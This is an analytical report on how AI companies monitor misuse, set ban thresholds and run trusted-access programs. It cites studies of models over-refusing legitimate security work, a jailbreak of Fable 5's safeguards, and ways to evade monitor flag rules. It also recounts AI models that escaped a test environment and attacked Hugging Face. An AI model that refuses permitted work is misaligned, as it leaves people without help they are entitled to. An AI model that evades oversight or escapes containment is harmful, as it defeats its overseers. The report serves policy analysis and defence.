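# Wrongful bans and trusted-access programs in AI misuse monitoring

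## How AI companies detect misuse and act against accounts

Misuse monitoring is an AI company's use of automated and human checks to find harmful use of its systems. The checks cover both what people ask the systems and what the systems do for them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both monitor their traffic this way. Each publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models, such as planning violence or breaking into other people's computers. When a check finds a likely violation, the company can take action ranging from blocking one answer to closing the account and, in rare cases, reporting the person to the police.

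A good deal of honest work resembles misuse. Dual-use work relies on methods that serve attack as well as protection or research. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its network before a criminal does, probes for weak points and writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), just as the criminal would. The work of biologists studying dangerous viruses and novelists writing a convincing bomber can also look like misuse.

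A shop that sells lock picks has the problem on a small scale. Suppose 1,000 people come in for a set over a year, 990 of them locksmiths and hobbyists and 10 of them burglars. The clerk judges by looks and turns away 20 people, of whom 5 are burglars and 15 are legitimate customers, or false positives. His false positive rate is the share of legitimate customers he turned away, 15 out of 990, or about 1.5%. His precision is the share of the people he turned away who were burglars, 5 out of 20, or 25%. His recall is the share of burglars he turned away, 5 out of 10, or 50%. So the clerk can turn away very few of his legitimate customers and still be wrong about most of the people he turns away, and the share he is wrong about grows as burglars become rarer.

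### From the request to the flag

One example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 for Codex, its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. High means, roughly, that a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do either, but it added safeguards because it could not rule out the possibility.

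Those safeguards depend on sorting cyber requests by risk. "Low risk dual use" covers legitimate or educational requests that could plausibly help an attacker. "High risk dual use" covers complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an agent, large-scale scanning and the use of attack tools against hardened systems, as long as nobody steals or destroys anything. The next category up is "harmful actions" on other people's systems, such as working malware, credential theft and data copying.

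Suppose a user asks Codex to find a flaw in a well-defended web server and write a working exploit for it. The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained the model to comply fully with low-risk requests, refuse harmful actions, and "safe-complete" high-risk dual-use requests, which means giving as much help as possible while leaving out the risky part. The OpenAI document that describes this training also describes a model that completes dual-use requests generally, so it is hard to know how much of the exploit this user would get. If the model refuses, the user loses only that answer and can rephrase the request.

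The request also passes through a monitor, which works separately from the model and covers prompts, answers and the agent's use of tools. First, a fast classifier, a model that scores text for signs of a given kind of content, picks out material about cybersecurity. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such material. A slower reasoning model then assigns that material to a risk category. If the exploit lands in a high-risk category, the system can block it and creates a flag, which is a record of suspected misuse.

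OpenAI tested the reasoning model on hard examples labelled by cybersecurity experts, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between low and high risk. On users' prompts, recall was 77.8% and precision 37.1%. On the model's answers, recall was 88.8% and precision 24.1%, so about three in four flagged answers did not belong in the high-risk or harmful categories. OpenAI openly accepted this because it put catching dangerous exchanges ahead of sparing harmless ones. It chose the test cases for their difficulty, so precision on ordinary traffic, for which it gave no figure, could be quite different.

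The experts labelled only the content, so these numbers measure how well the monitor identifies text about advanced exploitation. A tester with a signed contract may have written a correctly flagged text, so even a monitor with perfect precision on this test would keep flagging legitimate users.

OpenAI's monitor also misses things, which is a reason not to simply loosen it. In one campaign, outside testers spent 2,151 hours looking for gaps, and expert labellers confirmed 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not.

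### From the flag to the account

At launch, the system sent traffic flagged as high-risk to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex developers. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but warned that it could include legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security. At first, only a test version of the command-line client showed a message about the switch, with other clients to follow within days. Developers who used the API, the interface through which their own software calls the model, could see the answering model's name in request logs.

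Rerouting could apply to the whole account, not just the suspicious request. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. However, it still uses some account-level checks. According to its guidance for GPT-5.6, a later model, a high volume of recent cyber or biology requests can trigger additional safety checks on every request from the account, regardless of subject. The checks are temporary, but new risky-looking activity extends them. A person who does security work all day is more likely to trigger them than someone who asks one odd question.

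Companies look at accounts as a whole because some misuse shows only in a pattern of activity. For Codex, OpenAI counts strikes against each account and weighs the potential for real harm and the user's apparent intent. Flagged sessions get further automated analysis, and people review certain high-risk cases. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company uses software to summarise each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks harmful only in bulk, such as an automated influence campaign. For its computer-use feature, which lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic's staff review users flagged by this method, and the company acts if they confirm a violation.

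A company's suspicion of an account can also affect the answers that account gets later, so two people can ask the same question and get different replies. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk.

Human review usually comes late in the process, and some measures take effect before it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes human review for threats of violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. In the API, OpenAI may limit access to its most cyber-capable models while the review is under way, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

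### What the user loses and is told

OpenAI's measures run roughly as follows, from the mildest to the most severe. A user need not pass through them in order.

| Step | What the user loses | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or partial answer | One answer, or part of one | The reply itself makes it plain |
| Extra check or withheld answer | Time, or one answer | An on-screen message |
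| Rerouting (February 2026 design) | The stronger model's abilities | A notice in the client; the model's name in API logs |
| Warning | Nothing yet | An email with an appeal link |
| Temporary suspension or limit | The account, or one model, for a time | An email with an appeal link; in the API, an error code |
| Permanent closure | The account and everything in it | An email with the reason and an appeal link |
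| Report to the authorities | The privacy of the conversation | OpenAI describes no notice to the user |

According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns ChatGPT users or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only in "a very limited set of circumstances". When a GPT-5.6 answer fails the extra check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says such a notice does not by itself mean it has found that the user broke the rules. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware with Claude, Anthropic's software can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides Claude's replies. Anthropic does not mention notifying the user when this happens.

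OpenAI says a warning does not remove access, but further violations can lead to account closure. If a business using the API has not attached a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole business from the model when one user's traffic looks suspicious. With identifiers, OpenAI can cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. The business can ask support to restore access before the seven-day restriction ends.

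A ban takes away a user's account, history and subscription at once, whereas a refusal leaves them intact. OpenAI may also close a banned person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. In a forum post, *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, a paying customer described losing ChatGPT, Codex, a personal subscription and years of stored conversations overnight, after a termination email linked to the customer's company. Outsiders cannot check the customer's account of events, and according to OpenAI's guidance, closure notices give a reason. Still, the post shows how much a person can lose with one account. People banned by Anthropic can still log in to delete their account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

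OpenAI has separate criteria for reporting users to the authorities. For apparent child sexual abuse material, it bans the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. It notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of violence to others.

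In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after its automated system detected the account and human reviewers examined it. The company saw no credible and imminent planning, so it did not contact the police. The following February, Canadian police allege, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, then wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now report the same account to the police. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. Under the looser criteria, OpenAI presumably reports more people who planned nothing, but the letter does not estimate how many.

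### Why the text does not settle it

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to patch a program or a thief who has copied somebody else's program and wants a way in. Under OpenAI's rules, the difference is whether the user has permission. The cyber abuse policy that OpenAI sets out for professional users forbids compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond the authorization given.

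A security tester's permission is recorded in a contract or in a client's email naming the systems the tester may attack, but OpenAI sees only prompts, answers and tool use. The user can say that the client agreed, but a criminal can make the same claim. Reviewing the account over a longer period may reveal intent, if someone names a victim or asks how to launder a ransom. If the review shows only months of exploit writing, the user could be either a tester or an attacker. In its system card, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and expects its monitor to flag some valuable uses of the model.

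Companies have two remedies. One is to correct mistakes through an appeal, in which the user explains the work and the company reviews its decision. By then the user has already lost access, perhaps in the middle of a job, and OpenAI does not guarantee that an appeal will restore it.

The other approach is to identify professionals beforehand. A trusted-access program verifies users and then relaxes some blocks for them. OpenAI launched one, Trusted Access for Cyber, the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and businesses could apply for a whole team. OpenAI has since renamed the program Daybreak and split it into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for approved organizations that do penetration testing and exploit development.

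How much Blue access relaxes the safeguards depends on the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* admits that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can block legitimate defensive work and says that Blue access "removes those guardrails". The company's help page describes a more limited change, saying that by November 2026 Blue reduced refusals on some models and left the standard safeguards in place on Astra. Approved users must also switch Daybreak on before it has any effect, and they remain subject to monitoring. OpenAI verifies who the tester is, but it still has to rely largely on trust that a particular client agreed to a particular attack.

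## Choosing when to block, review or ban

Once a monitor has flagged someone, the company can block the answer, send the case to a reviewer, or close the account. The right choice depends on how likely the flagged person is to be misusing the system. As the lock-pick shop example showed, that likelihood can be low even when the classifier rarely flags innocent users.

### When misuse is rare

Imagine a company with 10 million accounts (all the numbers in this example are invented). One account holder in 10,000 misuses the system, so there are 1,000 misusers and 9,999,000 innocent users. The company's classifier catches 95% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users. It therefore flags 950 misusers and 9,999 innocent users. The classifier's precision is 950 out of 10,949, or 8.7%. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten innocent people for each misuser.

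This happens because innocent account holders outnumber misusers by so much that even a tiny share of them is larger than nearly all of the misusers combined. If 1 account holder in 1,000 were a misuser, 49% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. At the example's lower rate of misuse, the company would have to cut its false positive rate about tenfold, without missing any more misusers, for half of its flags to be correct.

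A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust its flags. Working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Energy's laboratories, Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it doesn't separate missed misuse from false alarms. A classifier with 96% accuracy might flag no harmless conversations, or it might flag 4% of them. In the second case, if 1 conversation in 10,000 were concerning, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong.

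Human review can catch many of these false flags. Suppose reviewers look at all 10,949 flagged accounts, confirm 90% of the true flags and clear 95% of the false ones. That leaves 855 misusers and about 500 innocent users flagged, so precision rises from 8.7% to about 63%. But reviewers also mistakenly clear 95 misusers, in addition to the 50 the classifier missed.

The 95% is the weakest assumption in this calculation. Reviewers see only the innocent users who looked enough like misusers to be flagged, and they may see the classifier's score before they have formed their own view. If they tend to accept the classifier's flags and clear only half of the false ones, about 5,000 innocent users remain and precision is only 15%. If they confirm every flag, precision is 8.7%, the same as without review. A company can check for this by hiding the score from some reviewers and by adding accounts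 it knows to be harmless to the queue. OpenAI gives no figure for how often its expert reviewers overrule the Codex monitor.

A second check adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first, which is presumably as true of people as of software. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from software. It describes the classifiers that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity while the model writes, and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The final verdict combines both scores. On about 7,000 attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks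 through than pairing the two classifiers.

This design also shows why frequent errors are acceptable in a check that only passes cases on for further checking. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Only about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges was therefore flagged, and users did not notice that the others had been escalated. False positives do more harm when cases are escalated to people. OpenAI warns that they swell the review queue and can delay the detection of real attackers, so low precision is a security problem as well as unfair to users.

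### How flags pile up on heavy users

So far this report has treated each account as receiving a single verdict. In practice a monitor judges every request, and a company may act only after several flags, as OpenAI does with its strikes. A rule of three flags in a year is much harsher on people who use the system a lot, even though it sounds lenient.

Take an innocent user who makes 10,000 requests a year, and suppose the false positive rate per request is 0.01%. This person can expect one false flag a year. If *m* is the expected number of false flags, the chance of getting at least three is very nearly

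1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

For *m* = 1 this comes to 8%. Someone who makes only 500 requests a year has an *m* of 0.05 and a chance of about 1 in 50,000. If the heavy user is a security tester, whose everyday requests look like attacks, a false positive rate of 0.1% per request is plausible. Then *m* is 10, and the chance of reaching three flags within the year is 99.7%, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of the tester's requests.

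The formula assumes that false flags are independent of each other, which is doubtful. A tester who spends an afternoon on one exploit may collect five flags in an hour and then none for months. Suppose false flags always arrive in bursts of five, with the yearly averages unchanged. The three-flag rule then catches 18% of the heavy ordinary users instead of 8%, because one burst is enough. It catches 86% of the specialists instead of 99.7%, because some of them have no burst that year. If the company counts each burst as one strike, the rule catches 0.1% of the heavy ordinary users and 32% of the specialists.

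Three independent flags would be strong evidence against a user. But if all three have the same innocent cause, such as the user's job, the second and third add almost nothing to the first.

A company can also count flags over a shorter period, or use the share of requests flagged instead of the number. The table applies three such rules to the two innocent users above, assuming that flags are independent.

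| Rule | Heavy ordinary user caught within a year | Specialist caught within a year | How a misuser can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flags in a year | 8% | 99.7% | Spread the work over several accounts |
| Three flags in one calendar month | 0.1% | 48% | Work slowly |
| Flags on at least 0.2% of the year's requests | Practically never | 0.3% | Add harmless requests |

The rate rule looks best here, but that is partly because 0.2% happens to be twice this specialist's usual rate. A specialist with flags on 0.3% of requests would almost always break it. A light user with one flag in 100 requests would also break it, at 1%, unless the company required a minimum number of flags. And the rule would miss an attacker who hides 15 serious requests among 10,000 harmless ones. A sensible combination might count separate episodes within a short window and send even a single very serious episode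 straight to review.

None of these rules can distinguish a specialist from an attacker who does the same things equally often. OpenAI required frequent users of Codex's high-risk cyber functions to verify their identity. This added a different kind of evidence, so many flags led to a further check before any ban.

### Weighing the two mistakes

How sure should a company be before it acts? That depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let *p* be the probability that the user is misusing the system, C_wrong the cost of acting against an innocent user, and C_miss the cost of leaving a misuser alone. Acting does damage only if the user is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Not acting does damage only if the user is a misuser, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first, and rearranging gives

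p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Suppose that wrongly blocking one answer does 1 unit of harm and letting a harmful answer through does 20. Blocking is then justified when the chance that the answer is harmful exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A wrongful ban is far worse for the user. If it does 300 units of harm and leaving a misuser's account open does 100, a ban is justified only when the chance of misuse exceeds 75%. In the worked example, a classifier flag means an 8.7% chance of misuse, which would justify blocking an answer but not closing an account. If careful reviewers confirm the flag, the chance rises to 63%, which is still too low for a ban but might justify a warning or a temporary limit.

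Those percentages are averages, but the rule applies to each case separately. Some of the confirmed cases will be close to certain and others doubtful, and the company should ban only in the near-certain ones. A classifier score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of misuse only if the company has checked that about nine in ten cases with that score in live traffic were misuse.

The bar for a ban is lower when the possible harm is catastrophic. If a missed misuser might help start an epidemic, C_miss could be a million units, and the bar would drop from 75% to 0.03%. At that level, a company could ban more than 3,000 innocent people for each misuser and still be following the rule.

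Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, accepting the many false positives it expected because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It had also limited the harm that a wrongful block does to users. When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead and the user gets a notice, which Anthropic calls "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Both halves of the formula therefore supported a very low threshold for blocking.

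The same reasoning gives much less support to mass bans, because C_miss should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If the company has already blocked the dangerous answer, a ban prevents only harm from answers the person would have got later. It may not prevent even that if the person can open a second account, as the attacker in Tumbler Ridge did. So a catastrophic risk justifies blocking widely and reviewing quickly more easily than it justifies closing accounts on weak evidence.

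The harm a company prevents also depends on what people can get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The case for that change looks weak if judged only by the harm prevented. But the US government had put export controls on the model after learning of the Amazon report, so Anthropic also had a strong regulatory reason to close the gap.

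One objection to setting thresholds this way is that nobody can estimate the harms involved. There is no agreed measure of the harm from a lost account, let alone from a small contribution to an epidemic, so a company could choose whatever numbers produce the threshold it already wanted.

Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of missing a misuser and the harm of a wrongful ban, even if no one has written it down. A company that bans automatically at 8.7% precision is treating a missed misuser as at least ten times as bad as a wrongful ban. One that waits until it is 75% sure is treating a wrongful ban as three times as bad as a missed misuser. People can debate whether these ratios are reasonable without agreeing on how bad either mistake is in absolute terms.

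Companies often set thresholds without mentioning the harm each kind of mistake does. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how Anthropic set the thresholds for an earlier generation of its weapons classifiers. Anthropic limited false positives, then chose the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI instead fixed the minimum share of cyber content that its first-stage cyber classifier had to catch, and both choices imply a judgement about which mistake is worse.

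I think the reply works well for ordinary misuse such as spam or simple malware, where a guess within a factor of two or three is good enough. It is weaker for catastrophes. If C_miss could be anything from 10,000 to a million units, the probability of misuse needed to justify a ban could be anything from 3% down to 0.03%, and no classifier's probabilities are likely to be reliable in that range. It is then more useful to lower C_wrong by choosing actions that do little damage to an innocent person and are easy to undo.

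### Published rates on live traffic

Anthropic has published several figures for how often its safeguards stop real users. They do not all count the same thing.

| Safeguard | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype weapons classifiers (2025 paper) | Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Improved version, broad weapons rules (2025 paper) | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
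| Improved version, chemical weapons only (2025 paper) | Extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Second generation (December 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries flagged for refusal | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch (June 2026) | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | Under 5% |

The first three figures come from Sharma and colleagues. They designed the prototype to put resistance to attack above almost everything else, so it refused nearly half of all traffic. The improved versions used better training data and recalibrated thresholds. The versions behind the 1.74% and 0.38-point figures also differ in scope, since the second covered only chemical weapons. That version still blocked 95% of a large set of attack attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. So a low refusal rate and strong protection can go together, at least on that test.

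Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the later fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as a drop of 87%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts extra refusals per conversation and the second counts refused queries. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which makes the drop a little under a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final design had a much lower running cost and resisted attacks better.

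Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the figure is best read as a rough ceiling on the average false positive rate. That ceiling is impressively low, but still too high to base bans on. At that rate, an innocent user making 10,000 requests a year would get up to five false flags on average. With an average of five, a rule that banned users after three flags would ban 88% of these innocent heavy users if the flags were independent. The paper is about refusing answers and proposes no such rule.

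The more serious gap is that each of these figures is an average over all users. Suppose specialists make 1% of all requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of theirs and 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be 0.05%, the same as Anthropic's, but a specialist who makes 10,000 requests a year would get 400 false flags.

The real distribution seems to be lopsided in this way. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise in false positives was "more noticeable" for questions about chemistry. The figure of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 dates from its launch, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. So biologists could barely use the model for biology, even though a typical user would hardly have noticed the safeguards. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which mostly helped people with everyday health and study questions. Anthropic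 said Fable 5 still fell back on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and so was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Specialized workloads in other fields can also differ from the average. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on a later model's system card, reports that safety classifiers triggered on 42% of the FrontierBench benchmark with Fable 5 and on 5% with Opus 5. Anthropic has occasionally said how concentrated a safeguard's effect is. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes its estimate that another Fable 5 safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The traffic average therefore understates the effect on those organizations.

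A published false positive rate depends on what the company meant to block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It deliberately blocks penetration testing, bug hunting for rewards and exploit development, while acknowledging that they are part of security professionals' daily work. Blocking a licensed tester from doing this work is therefore not a false positive by Anthropic's definition. The definition can also change between models. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the successor model's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, in part because the company now allows users to look for software vulnerabilities with it. Some of that improvement therefore comes from a change in the rules, but the announcement does not give the share.

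## Telling authorized security work from attack

Security professionals run into both deliberate and mistaken blocks. In a deliberate block, the company has decided to stop a kind of work for anyone it has not verified, as Anthropic did with penetration testing on Fable 5. In a mistaken block, the classifier stops something the company never meant to block, such as a developer's routine work on their own code. Better classifiers should reduce the mistakes but can do much less about the deliberate blocks, because the conversation usually doesn't show whether the user is authorized.

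### What defenders do that looks like attack

| Work | Why it resembles an attack | What makes it legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit validation | The defender runs working attack code to see whether a reported flaw is real | The defender owns the test system or has the owner's consent |
| Malware analysis | The analyst takes a malicious program apart and pastes its code into the conversation | The analyst wants to detect or remove the program |
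| Penetration testing | The tester breaks in, collects passwords and moves from machine to machine | A contract names the systems, methods and dates |
| Bug bounty | A stranger probes a company's live systems | The company has publicly invited such probing and pays for flaws |
| Incident response | The responder feeds an intruder's commands to an AI system | The responder works for the victim |

Whether a security test is authorized depends on who owns the system, whether the owner gave permission, and which systems and dates the permission covers. For example, a hospital group might hire a tester for one week under a contract that covers its patient portal but not the network that runs its infusion pumps. During that week, the tester asks an AI agent to get past a login page. The request is authorized if the page belongs to the portal, but it breaks the contract, and perhaps the law, if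 the page belongs to the pump network. After the contract ends, the same request is unauthorized on both systems. The request contains only an address and a sentence about a login page, so a classifier that reads nothing else can't tell whether it is authorized.

A target's address doesn't even reliably show who owns it. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused to attack a well-known website but agreed to attack "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. It treated a local address as a sign of a harmless test server. But a user can point a famous address at a test server on their own machine, and an attacker can make a local address lead to somebody else's server.

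Jones and colleagues want agents to examine the target before deciding whether to test it. An agent could fetch the page, check the certificate that identifies the server and work out who runs it. These checks would expose a production server disguised as a test server, but they wouldn't show whether the user has a contract to test it. In one of their examples, a user who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer asks Claude Code to test a staging site, and Claude Code refuses because it can't verify the claim. Jones and colleagues consider that refusal appropriate, but they warn that agents that refuse all such tests would be useless to professionals.

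Jones and colleagues propose refusing to help with any attack on government, healthcare, power or transport systems, allowing all attacks on obvious practice targets, and judging everything else by context. Under this rule, a tester hired by a hospital would get no help, even with a valid contract. Most security work falls into the last group, as they acknowledge, so the rule leaves most of the hard cases open. Anthropic instead has a separate tier of its verification program for authorized testing of critical infrastructure.

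Authorization is easier to check for bug bounties in one respect, because the permission is public. An agent with web access could read the company's rules and check whether they cover the target, although it couldn't tell whether the hunter will report the flaw or sell it. But many hunters work alone, with no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic currently offers individual applicants only its defensive tier, which covers validating vulnerabilities but not penetration testing.

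### Why a claim of permission proves little

A user can tell the model that the target's owner authorized the work. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models attacked a test system in 400 runs under instructions that described the work as authorized penetration testing. Whenever a model refused, it went ahead after being told once more that the work was authorized. Attackers can easily misuse a model that becomes less cautious after such an assurance.

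A model penalizes honest users if it becomes more suspicious when they say their work is authorized. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned permission or a defensive role and 11.6% of the others. When such a prompt also contained a word like "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate reached 50%.

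That last figure is uncertain because, judging from the published percentages, it seems to rest on about ten prompts, five of which the models refused. The students who mentioned permission may also have been asking for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues made a better comparison by keeping the task the same and rewriting refused prompts without the claim of permission. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Chance could explain part of the fall, since a model sometimes accepts on a second try a request it refused on the first. Still, the result gives defenders little reason to expect that explaining the job will make a model less likely to refuse.

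### How often models refuse legitimate security work

Every prompt in the competition came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive. Campbell and colleagues counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of prompts. They included vague advice that avoided practical detail, so the rate of outright refusals was presumably lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download and run, refused 6.6%.

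Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off a computer's weak points), 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, and none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained attack vocabulary, compared with 11.2% of the rest.

In a further test, Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts the models had refused. A program that knew only whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of permission did little better than chance. One that used a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning ranked a refused prompt above an accepted one about 83% of the time. The models seem to have learned to refuse dangerous-sounding subjects in general, rather than particular keywords. Much defensive work falls within those subjects, so deleting words from a blocklist would not stop the models from refusing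 it.

These models date from 2024, so the 12.2% is weak evidence of how often current systems refuse. Jones and colleagues tested a later generation on website attacks, running each model in OpenAI's Codex software. The targets in one test were harmless dummy pages that appeared under the addresses of real sites. Another test targeted real sites in the four always-refuse sectors, passed through a proxy that added vulnerable pages.

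| Model | Refused harmless dummy pages | Refused real sites with planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every harmless target and attacked every real one, the opposite of the correct behavior in both tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful to a legitimate tester, but mainly because it rarely refused anything. Jones and colleagues wanted agents to look at the target, recognize it as real and then refuse, but only 18 of 800 runs in the test with real sites ended that way. So a company can't treat a high or low refusal rate as a sign that a model has good judgement.

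Both studies measure the model's own refusals, not blocks by a separate classifier. Helton (2026) describes such a block in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In April 2026, he asked Claude Code about patterns in new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that a version-control program runs automatically. He got an error message about "violative cyber content" and a link to Anthropic's verification form. Attackers do hide commands in such scripts, but he had asked about configuration options.

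PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that other researchers had to restart their whole session after a block. It also notes Anthropic's warning that its safeguards may flag legitimate defensive work. Tim Becker, whom it cites, argues that the blocks mostly affect defenders because serious attackers run their own models. He is probably right about the most careful attackers. But Jones and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that states and criminal groups have begun using AI agents in their operations, so there are real attackers for the blocks to stop.

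### A block during a live attack

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

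Hugging Face's disclosure names no provider, but a later technical write-up, which PromptArmor quotes, reports that Claude Opus and Fable refused a large part of the work. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders in the middle of an attack can't risk "getting your account flagged", though he did not report that Hugging Face had been banned.

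The disclosure recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, though it explicitly does not argue against safeguards on commercial models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises security teams to plan for such blocks. This advice is sensible for a company with the hardware and staff to follow it, but a small firm may have neither. If that firm applies for verified access only after a break-in, it could still be waiting during the hours that matter most.

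### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting of February 2026

A week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, some paying customers noticed that they were getting a different model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread, one of them described a coding session that became slower and felt different during the afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered at 20:41 on 12 February. Another comment appears to come from someone who had the same problem after verifying their identity.

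Users lost access to the model because of OpenAI's cyber monitor, though forum users also blamed a bug that had flagged people by mistake and that OpenAI had apparently fixed. Users could regain access by verifying their identity, as OpenAI confirmed in a reply that a customer quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI also asked users to report wrong decisions through Codex's feedback command.

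OpenAI forecast that the change would affect a very small portion of traffic, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken rerouting. It gave no other public indication of scale, such as a later count or the share of users affected.

Customers had to discover the problem themselves. Users can complain about a refusal because they see it, but those who are silently given a weaker model may just conclude that the product has got worse, in which case the company never hears about its mistake.

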